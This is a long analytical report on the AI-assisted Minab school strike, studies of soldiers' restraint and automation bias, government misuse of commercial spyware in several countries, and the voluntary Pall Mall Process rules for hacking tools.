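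The missile hit its intended target, which American databases still listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility because the building had once been part of the base. Over the years, walls, separate entrances, a playground and painted sports markings had become visible in satellite images. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database that targeting staff used. This account comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with the inquiry, as summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency runs both that database and its delayed replacement, and that the agency did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked.

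In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead the Pentagon's own investigation. The inquiry is administrative, not criminal, but it can recommend discipline. The findings reached Central Command in April. An official said, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

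Outside bodies reached legal conclusions first. Amnesty found that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, a serious violation of the laws of war. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the mission's conclusion that US forces targeted the building intentionally rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. That is compatible with the officials' account of an outdated record, because a crew can deliberately aim at a building it has mistaken for something else. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

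### What the Maven system did

Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System, the military's AI targeting platform, recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, and Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't choose or remove targets by itself.

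Even if a human made the final decision, how much Maven contributed to the mistake remains largely open. If Maven simply displayed an entry from the old database, an officer with a paper list could have made the same mistake, and the people who kept the record are at fault. If it ranked the site highly, or gave a record more than a decade old the same confidence as a recent one, it made the error harder to catch. It may also have contributed by speeding up the work. Officials described compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, and a person with thousands of proposed targets to approve has less time to check each one. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control such systems. Probably only the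 unpublished findings can settle which of these happened, and they may not settle it fully.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. These changes are evidence that software could have flagged the school as a doubtful target before the strike, if someone had asked for that function earlier.

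The remaining staff of the civilian protection center have been building such tools too. They used Maven to develop a fuller picture of civilian life around a target, which one defence official called a "better layer of protection". They also developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The reported figure measures only speed, and an assistant working from an outdated record would still produce a wrong assessment.

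### Whether the cuts caused the deaths

Former staff of the programme believe it could have saved the school. They told ProPublica that planners would have begun mapping civilian sites months earlier and would have updated the no-strike list. It is not publicly known whether the school was on that list. The Just Security article on the inspector general's report also argues that without specialists on the civilian environment, targeting staff are more likely to rely on outdated data. The argument is plausible, because the specialists' job was to find this kind of error. But several of the people making it lost their jobs in the cuts, and they are more confident than the evidence justifies.

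The wrong entry was much older than the cuts. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, and nobody corrected the record even while the programme was growing. At most, the cuts removed a chance to catch an existing mistake. It is unknown how good that chance was, because the center was not due to reach full capability until the end of 2025 and had never supported a war of this size.

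The scale of the fighting also changed. Cooper told Congress that US forces had used 13,629 munitions in the Iran campaign. The drone campaign in Pakistan consisted of about 400 strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that one munition in 10,000 hits a civilian building that targeting staff have misidentified. A campaign of Pakistan's size would probably never produce such a strike, while one of Iran's size would produce one or two under the same rules. Disasters also happened when more of the checks were in place, as in Kunduz.

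Several other changes came at the same time. According to current and former officials, Trump and his aides let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people and places they could strike. Hegseth had already fired the senior lawyers. If harm per strike did rise, researchers could not tell which of these changes was responsible, because no comparable command fought the same war with its full staff. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. If so, staffing matters less than whether commanders had any reason to listen to the center.

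The cuts also ended work on the database of civilian harm, which made their effect harder to measure. When a senator asked Cooper in May about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, he said that his command had not looked into them. Five days later he said that he and his team had spent the weekend looking into the reports and had matched only Minab to a US strike. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in the war. A comparison based on official figures could therefore show harm falling after the cuts because fewer people were counting it. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem in Pakistan by using outside counts, and any serious study of the Iran war would have to do the same.

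### The Pentagon's argument for fewer checks

Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that another layer of oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. Hegseth denounces "stupid rules of engagement" as a burden on soldiers. He also denies that fewer staff means less accountability. After Minab, according to The Daily Beast, he said that "where things happen that need to be investigated, we will investigate."

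Many senior officers disagree with him about the cost. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts put missions and their own troops at greater risk. A strike on the wrong target wastes a munition and leaves staff to deal with the consequences. General Dan Caine, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote during his confirmation that commanders "see positive impacts" from the programme. Retired general Stanley McChrystal has long argued that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies.

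Evidence on whether stricter rules hold commanders back is mixed. In Pakistan, neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed dropped suddenly when the near-certainty rule seems to have taken hold, though both were lower on average in later years. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko, Raman and Kreps concluded that "no such trade-off exists" between protecting civilians and security, and noted that no attack on the American homeland had come from Pakistan. That conclusion is too strong, because attacks on the homeland are rare under any rule and the drones in Pakistan partly served to protect troops fighting in neighboring Afghanistan. Their longer study mentions such a trade-off in Afghanistan, where McChrystal created an award for "courageous restraint". The initiative soon collapsed because it saved civilians but led to more American casualties.

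The argument that legal review takes too long is strongest when troops are under fire and stopping to answer a lawyer's question could lead to deaths. It is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. Planning for the Iran campaign had probably begun months before the first missile, and public maps had marked the site in Minab as a school since at least 2013. Central Command has since strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, so it evidently believes it has time for these checks.

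## Experiments and surveys of soldiers, officers and the public

A doubt about the school in Minab could have stopped the strike only if someone had raised it and a commander had acted on it. Researchers can study the second step by giving many soldiers the same dilemma and changing one detail at random, such as whether a lawyer has objected. Because each soldier's version is random, a selection effect can't explain a difference in the answers. But such experiments measure only what people say they would do.

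### Teaching officers to take risks for civilians

Soldiers often have to choose between winning, protecting their own unit and sparing civilians. Andrew Bell, a researcher who has worked for the Red Cross, calls this the "combatant's trilemma". *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (Bell 2022) compares future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point, a four-year college, with those in a part-time programme at civilian universities. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell 2024) also includes a three-month officer school and reports a total of 1,126 trainees. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the laws of war.) All three programmes teach the same rules, but West Point teaches them for more hours.

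Bell asked the trainees whether they would put members of their own unit at risk to limit civilian deaths. Beginners in all three programmes were undecided or put their unit first. Trainees finishing the two lighter programmes answered much as the beginners had, while those finishing West Point put civilians ahead of their unit. Civilian students' answers didn't change between the start and end of university, so growing older and getting a degree can't explain the shift. The lighter training did have some effect when the choice was between civilians and a military objective.

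Each trainee answered only once, at the start or at the end, so the beginners and the finishers were different people. If cadets who cared least about civilians dropped out more often, part of the apparent change would be due to selection. Cadets also arrive with views of their own. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 units of the part-time programme who were about to become officers. Those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection more weight than those who leaned Republican.

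Bell surveyed US Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their officers to find out whether training affects conduct in war. West Point graduates enforced the laws of war more often than other officers but were no stricter about other rules, which suggests that the difference comes from what they learned rather than a general taste for discipline. They also seemed to give more weight to ethics and to protecting civilians, but those differences were not statistically significant. Units whose leaders stressed ethics were much more likely to put civilians first, even after Bell controlled for enemy threat, morale and discipline. However, each veteran rated both the leader and the unit, and a veteran proud of his service might rate both highly.

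### What a lawyer's objection changes

In 2004 the Red Cross concluded that it should teach the laws of war as a matter of orders and discipline, not morality. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 Red Cross study by Terry and McQuinn, revised that advice. Bell surveyed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers for the study, which makes it one of the few sources on an army outside the West.

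In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise their commander whether to strike a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some read only this scenario. Others also read that the unit's legal officer thought the strike would break the laws of war, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Officers responded more than other ranks to both objections, and the two together reduced officers' support for the strike the most. A separate experiment in both armies varied how many comrades objected to an operation. Opposition from half the unit moved soldiers towards restraint, and raising the share to three-quarters added little.

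This result is some of the most direct evidence that legal advice changes an individual's decision, but the lawyer in the scenario gave an unusually clear answer. Real advisers often have to say that the harm might be excessive, or that the intelligence looks old. The Australians also belonged to an army in which legal officers already had standing, so the result can't show how soldiers would treat a lawyer newly posted to an army that had never had one.

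Australian and Philippine soldiers generally gave poor ratings to the training they received from legal officers, whom they saw as generalists who had never been in combat, though junior Filipino soldiers thought highly of civilian lawyers from the Red Cross. Soldiers in both armies took the threat of punishment under national and military law more seriously than the threat of punishment under international law, but their comrades and the army's own values influenced them more than either threat.

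Fellow service members can also undermine the rules. The Australian military went through 11 formal investigations into violent initiation rituals and other abuse between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing.

Surveys cannot reproduce an order under fire, but an exercise at Australia's Royal Military College came closer. Instructors deprived cadets of food and sleep for a week and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they later heard the recordings. These cadets belonged to an army with lawyers, training and discipline, so survey answers from rested respondents probably overstate how much restraint soldiers would show in combat.

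### Armies and fighters without a legal service

The United States built the Armed Forces of Liberia from scratch, so that army offers a test of whether outsiders can teach professional norms. American trainers taught its soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. In *Mixed Messages*, Joyce (2021) used a survey experiment with its soldiers to study what happens when these norms conflict, as when a civilian government orders an abuse. The results gave preliminary evidence that the conflict weakens support for human rights. Joyce argues that soldiers in this position fall back on loyalty to each other. That would limit what a country with such norms can achieve by training other armies, since the human rights training may fail when it is needed.

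Rebel groups are even further from the Western model. Terry and McQuinn (2018), in *Behind the scenes*, wrote that more armed groups had appeared in the previous seven years than in the seven decades before, many with loose chains of command. Researchers compared groups for the main study using interviews, records of violence and fieldwork, so these findings are not experimental.

In Colombia, the left-wing guerrilla armies FARC and ELN both punished rape with death, and available records suggest their fighters committed it much less often than the country's paramilitaries did. The FARC had the stricter hierarchy, and its commanders supervised trials of members and civilians. Even allowing for its greater size, it carried out seven times as many massacres as the ELN and recruited four times as many minors. The FARC had a good deal of internal accountability, but used it to enforce its own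 rules, which treated "class enemies" as legitimate targets.

Two jihadist groups that governed parts of northern Mali in 2012 shared an ideology but behaved differently. Ansar Dine, which had family and tribal ties to the town of Kidal, kept the local Islamic judges, who endorsed a decision not to use corporal punishment there. MUJAO appointed new judges in the city of Gao, where thieves had their hands cut off. Ansar Dine's restraint weakened outside Kidal and over time, and its behaviour changed sharply after French troops arrested alleged sympathisers and searched camps.

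In South Sudan, armed cattle herders had codes of conduct backed by fear of spiritual contamination. In the 1990s a political leader argued that killing government soldiers carried no such danger, and people have used the same argument in the war that began in 2013. When fighters looted the town of Kodok in April 2017, they spared the padlocked hospital. The Red Cross had urged all sides to do so, but later concluded that a major reason was that commanders wanted to keep the population in place.

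Fighters without lawyers can still have limits on what they do. But a judge, an elder or a commander with other plans can change those limits quickly, and those limits may not match the laws of war. Terry and McQuinn found that the looser a group's structure, the more its restraint depends on people outside it.

### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is relying on it too little, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

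Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including urban residents of China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with some knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right, but the results suggest that a little familiarity with AI makes people rely on it most.

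Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was correct. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

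Cadets also paid attention to evidence about reliability. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, compared with 4.6 per cent when testing was unfinished. Among the public, the two rates were almost the same.

The experiment can't show that military training made the difference. Cadets knew more about AI, and they answered in 2025, three years after the public. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the adjustment may not capture everything that sets West Point cadets apart.

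Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training did not reduce it. That figure is doubtful because the comparison seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with a correct first answer, when nobody had a reason to switch. It has 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice that one would expect from 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

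Older officers are wary of handing over control to AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) showed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of imaginary military AI systems whose features varied at random. The officers rated their trust in each system, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, and systems that shared control with a human averaged 0.68. Civilian deaths mattered far more, with trust falling to 0.47 for systems that caused the most. Trust was higher under international regulation than under no regulation, and almost as high under American regulation.

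Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no significant difference to these officers' trust in it, which is mild evidence against the race argument. They might still accept a system they distrusted if they feared losing without it. Lushenko collected the answers in October 2023 and acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

Kahn and colleagues describe their study of an American military population as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Researchers have also surveyed Australian and South Korean soldiers about AI, but according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, this work is more descriptive than experimental. There seem to be no comparable studies of Chinese, Russian or Iranian officers. Surveys in 47 countries in 2024 and 2025 found that the public tends to trust AI more where democracy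 is weaker. If officers resemble their fellow citizens, automation bias may be worse in the armies that researchers have not tested.

### Foreign approval as a reward

Public opinion can put pressure on a government to obey the laws of war. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. If so, that pressure would be weakest when the enemy ignores the rules.

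People seem to judge foreign fighters differently. In 2019 political scientists described an imaginary civil war to 6,258 adults in France, Britain and the United States. They told each person whether each side was "following" or "violating" international law, varying the government's and the rebels' conduct separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was roughly 0.4 for a side that broke the law and 0.55 for one that obeyed it. The effect of one side's conduct didn't depend on what the other side did. In a follow-up with 549 Americans in 2024, the effect was larger when respondents read that important American interests were at stake.

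Support for costly help rose less. Among Americans, 16 per cent favoured sending troops to help law-abiding rebels, compared with 8.5 per cent for rebels who broke the law. In France, the rebels' conduct had no significant effect on support for economic aid or military intervention.

Such approval could give an armed group without lawyers a reason to hold back. Voters who hear that the group spares civilians may tolerate or demand help for it, and a group that expects such help could lose it by committing a massacre. Libya's rebels, for example, gained access to billions of dollars in frozen government funds after the United States recognised them in 2011.

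The experiment tested only whether information changes approval, not whether governments act on that approval or whether fighters expect them to. Respondents were also told who had obeyed the law, while in a real war both sides usually claim to have done so. An army could win approval without sparing anyone by advertising the precision of its targeting software to foreign audiences who cannot check it. The incentive also depends on who the patron is. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, whose drones reportedly came through the United Arab Emirates, have less reason to care what voters in Paris or London think.

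## Investigations of how governments used spyware

Investigations of spyware, unlike surveys and experiments, cover what governments did to particular journalists, politicians and activists, and whether each country's own checks restrained its government. They include only the cases that someone discovered.

### From a warning to a confirmed case

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has done the technical work on many of the known cases. One concerns Paragon, a company founded in Israel in 2019. Its spyware, Graphite, reportedly reads a phone's messaging apps instead of taking over the whole device. Citizen Lab's *Paragon’s Spyware* (2025) traces the case to a tip from a colleague. The researchers mapped the servers that Paragon and its customers seemed to use, and disclosed their findings. WhatsApp accused Paragon of trying to install its spyware on the phones of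 up to 90 journalists and others, according to TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*. WhatsApp warned the people affected, and Citizen Lab then examined some of their phones.

Such an examination looks for traces of an attack. An iPhone, for example, records which computers have been connected to it by cable. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* found such a record on the activist Andrey Pivovarov's phone. On 17 June 2021, while the Russian authorities were holding the phone, they connected it to a device whose identifier Citizen Lab had already linked to Cellebrite, an Israeli maker of forensic tools.

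These records can also mislead. Pivovarov's laptop seemed to show a successful login on the same day, which would have meant the police had his password. The researchers concluded that the login took place in 2024, after he got the laptop back. The battery had run flat, the clock had reset, and the system had restored the last date it had saved.

A trace of spyware usually identifies the product but not the customer who used it. Researchers also need the phone itself, and an owner who trusts them with it. Warnings from phone and app companies help researchers find such people. In April 2025 Apple warned a group of iPhone users, and two journalists among them let Citizen Lab analyse their phones. But a company can warn people only about attacks it has detected, and the warning doesn't name the government responsible.

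Court cases can reveal contracts and sworn statements, but a criminal court decides only whether the defendants are guilty. Parliamentary inquiries can examine broader questions, but they depend on governments for answers. In *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry, says that national governments refused to cooperate because they regarded spyware as a matter of national security.

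### Greece: the sellers convicted, the users unidentified

The Greek affair began in 2022, when the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the leader of a centre-left party said the state had spied on them with Predator, the spyware sold by Intellexa. The National Intelligence Service (EYP) had also been monitoring both men. A prosecutor has to approve EYP's wiretaps, but this check did not protect either of them.

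After the affair became public, the head of EYP and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs, according to *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The government called the monitoring of the party leader a mistake, said it had not known about it at the time, and denied any political involvement. It survived a vote of no confidence in 2023. Predator later turned up on dozens of phones.

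In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and three other people linked to the company of breaching the confidentiality of personal data in 2020 and 2021. The court sentenced each of them to a total of 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve at most eight years. The sentences are suspended until the appeal, due in December. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe.

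None of the four was an official, and nobody has established who ordered the spying. Dilian says that Intellexa sold only to governments and that they were responsible for how they used the technology. In July 2026 a lawyer for the victims asked the Supreme Court prosecutor to reopen the case, citing an Israeli court filing in which, he said, Dilian admitted selling Predator to the Greek authorities (Carassava, 2026, *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*). Such an admission would be strong evidence that the state had Predator, but not of who chose the targets.

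In November the Supreme Court prosecutor, Evangelos Bakelas, shelved the case again, this time after a complaint by a serving EYP officer (Μουστάκα, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* ["The wiretapping case is shelved again"], 2026). Koukakis has already turned to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that Greece never investigated his surveillance independently or effectively (Dnews, *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court*, 2026). Eight other victims are suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each.

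The two officials who lost their posts faced greater political consequences than officials in most countries have faced over spyware. But only the sellers have had to answer for the spying in court so far.

### Italy: lawful surveillance and an unexplained hack

Italy has a parliamentary committee, Copasir, that oversees its intelligence services. After the WhatsApp warnings in early 2025, Copasir investigated the use of Graphite by the foreign service, AISE, and the domestic one, AISI. It found that the services had targeted three activists, Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, and that the surveillance was lawful. The activists dispute the reasons the services gave and say the surveillance seriously violated their rights.

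As with weapons reviewers who approve everything, outsiders without the secret files can't tell whether Copasir was right or merely lenient.

The committee concluded that the services had not used Graphite against the journalist Francesco Cancellato, according to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. However, Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reported that prosecutors confirmed in March 2026 that someone had hacked his phone. Citizen Lab's own analysis had found that the attacker targeted him with Graphite. The committee and Citizen Lab could both be right if the attacker was another Italian agency or a foreign customer of Paragon, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker. John Scott-Railton, a Citizen Lab researcher, asked why earlier official inquiries had not confirmed the hack.

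By then Francesco Nicodemo, a political adviser, had become the fifth confirmed target. None of the Italian cases has led to a criminal conviction.

### Spain and Poland

In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that at least 65 people in or close to the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with spyware. The head of Spain's intelligence service, Paz Esteban, then told a closed parliamentary committee that a judge had approved surveillance of 18 people. The judge's approval was a real check, but it covered only about a quarter of the people on Citizen Lab's list. The government replaced Esteban in May, days after disclosing that the prime minister's phone had been hacked, so she may have lost her post for failing to protect ministers rather than for spying on Catalans. Rijtano reports that victims still cannot find out who spied on them or why, because the authorities cite national security.

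In Poland, Pegasus infected the phone of the politician Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's election campaign against the ruling Law and Justice party. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. Polish agencies needed a court's approval for such operations, but Brejza told Rijtano they obtained 85,000 of his messages, covering ten years. He says they found nothing against him, and that national television then broadcast altered versions of his conversations to discredit him.

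Court approval is a weak check when the agency seeking it is acting for the governing party. The judge hears only the agency's account of the suspect and may not know how much data a tool like Pegasus can collect.

Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and the next justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that state agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people from 2017 to 2022. The election therefore did more to expose the spying than the checks meant to prevent it. Criminal investigations are still moving slowly, and nobody has been convicted.

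The European Parliament's inquiry proposed remedies in 2023, including a fund for victims' legal costs, an independent laboratory to examine phones, and a notice to people after the authorities had spied on them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry, says that neither the European Commission nor the member states have acted on these proposals. According to in 't Veld, there have been more cases since, and governments "feel safe, untouchable".

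These cases show that a country with courts, oversight committees and a free press will not necessarily restrain its own use of spyware. Such countries may still abuse it less often than others do.

### Serbia and Russia

Serbia falls between these countries and a closed autocracy. It holds contested elections and has independent groups able to investigate the state, but protesters and opposition politicians face repression. In 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group working with Citizen Lab and Amnesty International, found that at least 14 people had been targeted with advanced spyware. The targets included activists and opposition party members, and the attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March.

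Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) later found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protests. Apple also warned Rade Bajić, who as a prosecutor had investigated official corruption in a failed project in Belgrade. Internal checks depend on people like him, and spying on them can reveal whom they suspect and who is helping them.

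The choice of targets suggests that Serbia's government operated the spyware, but the traces on these phones do not prove it. The evidence of state involvement is stronger in an earlier case. While the police were holding the phone of the journalist Slaviša Milanov, someone unlocked it with Cellebrite's tools, copied 1.6 gigabytes of data and installed spyware called NoviSpy. Amnesty's analysts found that NoviSpy contained comments in Serbian and communicated with servers in Serbia, and evidence linked it to the country's security agency, the BIA (TechNadu's *Serbian Police Unlock and Plant ‘NoviSpy’ Spyware on Journalist’s Phone via Cellebrite* (2024)). Cellebrite has since ended contracts in Serbia. Its product requires physical possession of the phone and Pegasus doesn't, so the Pegasus attacks of 2026 don't show that the authorities simply replaced one tool with the other.

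Russian authorities took Pivovarov, the former head of the political organisation Open Russia, off a plane in St Petersburg in May 2021 and confiscated his phone, so they did not need to hack it remotely. A court later sentenced him to four years in prison for running an "undesirable" organisation. The Interior Ministry's forensic centre searched the phone and wrote a formal expert report, which lists the Cellebrite products its staff used and their search terms, including opposition figures and a human rights lawyer. Hackers linked to Russia's FSB security service later tried to break into that lawyer's accounts, though Citizen Lab says only that the search and the hacking attempt may be connected.

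Pivovarov received a copy of the expert report as part of his prosecution. Russia therefore had a written procedure, an official expert and a court, but used them to prosecute a government critic. Counting procedures would rank the Russian case above the Greek one, where nobody has produced a document showing who authorised Predator.

### When the seller tries to enforce the rules

If a government's own checks fail, the company selling it spyware could impose conditions. Paragon bans its customers from targeting journalists and advertises safeguards against abuse, so its contracts with Italy tested whether such conditions work.

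Paragon and Copasir give different accounts of how the contracts ended. Paragon says it offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it cancelled the contracts when the authorities declined. According to Copasir's report, AISE and AISI suspended their use of Graphite on 14 February 2025 and later decided to end the contracts themselves, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported. In both accounts, the contracts ended without an answer on who had hacked the journalist.

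Ending a contract takes the spyware away from a customer, but it can also remove the seller's best chance to find out how the customer used it. A company that still supplies updates can refuse to send the next one until it sees the customer's records.

WIRED has since reported that Paragon has no technical way to know whether customers misuse its software, or to disable their access when they do. Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, relays that finding and the company's claim that its system stops working within about 12 hours without updates. If the claim is true, Paragon can cut a customer off by withholding updates, but it needs help to know when to do so. Its offer to Italy may mean that the records of targets are on the customer's system, where the company could examine them only with permission.

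The Washington think tank Third Way reports that NSO, the maker of Pegasus, also says it doesn't keep track of its customers' targets. Third Way finds this hard to believe. Intelligence services have reason to want NSO not to know, since few would let a foreign company see whom they investigate. A seller can enforce a condition it cannot check only when someone else, such as WhatsApp or Citizen Lab, exposes a breach.

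Cellebrite knew enough to stop selling to Russia but could not switch off the equipment it had already sold. In September 2020, a lawyer petitioned an Israeli court over the company's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes opposition figures. In March 2021, Cellebrite publicly cancelled its contracts with Russian and Belarusian customers. Three months later, the Russian authorities used its tools on Pivovarov's iPhone 12, a model less than a year old. Much of the equipment still worked without updates and could run offline. Cellebrite's licence said the company could disable its technology remotely, but earlier reporting suggested that this function was missing or didn't work.

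Cellebrite replied to Citizen Lab that any use in Russia after March 2021 was unauthorised, and that old equipment soon becomes useless against new phones. The second point is fair in the long run, but this kind of cut-off reduces use (q in the theory) only as people replace their phones, so it offered little protection to activists whom the police arrested in 2021. The company now says that it is moving customers to subscriptions, and that devices will stop working when a licence expires.

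Resellers can also keep supplying customers after a vendor cuts them off. Authorities in Hong Kong reportedly kept getting Cellebrite's products and updates through resellers after the company officially stopped selling there. Cellebrite has also ended contracts in Bangladesh and China, but apparently not in Kenya or Jordan, where Citizen Lab has used forensic evidence to confirm abuses.

Losing Italy as a customer doesn't seem to have hurt Paragon much, since a firm can afford to drop one customer when larger ones remain. Its American owner, AE Industrial Partners, has merged it with the cyber firm REDLattice, and the combined business had revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29 per cent more than the year before (Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). That figure doesn't separate Paragon's revenue from REDLattice's, but the owners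 are confident enough to plan a Nasdaq listing.

### How the United States justified buying from Paragon

One of those customers is the US government. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration had used Graphite, and in 2024 WIRED revealed a contract between Paragon and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. At least 36 civil society organisations called for transparency, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025).

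Executive Order 14093 bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant counterintelligence or security risks, or a significant risk that a foreign government will use it improperly. It doesn't ban all spyware, so an agency can justify a purchase by concluding that the product passes this test. A week after the ICE contract became public, the government ordered work on it to stop while officials checked whether it complied.

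The order halted the work, but only after a journalist had reported the contract. The government later reactivated the contract. Access Now, a digital rights group, points out that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone completed the review, and that public information doesn't show which services the contract covers.

Paragon says in its defense that it licenses its technology only to "a select group of global democracies", mainly the United States and its allies. Italy was one of them. What happened there matters to American agencies because, under the order, improper use by a foreign customer is one of the risks that can disqualify a product. If the Italian hack counts as improper use, officials would need to explain why it doesn't create a significant risk, and they have not done so publicly.

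### Voluntary rules: the Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in London in 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together to address the trade in hacking tools. Its first result was a code of practice for states in April 2025, which 27 countries have signed. The code is based on accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Under the code, governments should record each decision to use the tools and have a court, parliament or other independent authority review their use. When they license exports, they should consider whether the buyer might use the tools for internal repression. They should also provide remedies for victims.

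Much of the code lists the checks that failed in Europe. It is voluntary, and some of its wording is cautious. For example, it asks governments only to "explore" ways of excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticised it for not banning governments from buying high-risk spyware.

On 11 November 2026, 14 of the 43 countries represented at the conference endorsed a second set of guidelines, this time for the companies that develop, sell or finance the tools. The 14 included Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. The guidelines ask companies to vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and monitor for abuse. They also ask companies to stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and to "consider" remedies for victims. There are no penalties, so any pressure would have to come from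 governments that buy the tools or license their export, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*.

Human rights groups said this was too weak. Access Now had wanted stronger vetting of customers and mandatory kill switches that would let a seller disable a tool remotely. The Business and Human Rights Centre called for enforceable law, binding conditions in government contracts, and notice to victims. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, saw some good momentum in the process but said there was no clear way to track what countries do to carry out the commitments. These criticisms appear in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

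The French foreign ministry answered that a voluntary code is not "an optional code", because a government that gives its word in front of other governments has made a commitment. This appeal to reputation has some force with governments that care what others think. But a breach damages a government's reputation only if others find out about it, and the process doesn't yet require governments to report on themselves. Some participants also complained in 2025 that Britain and France were trying to restrict other states' access to the tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

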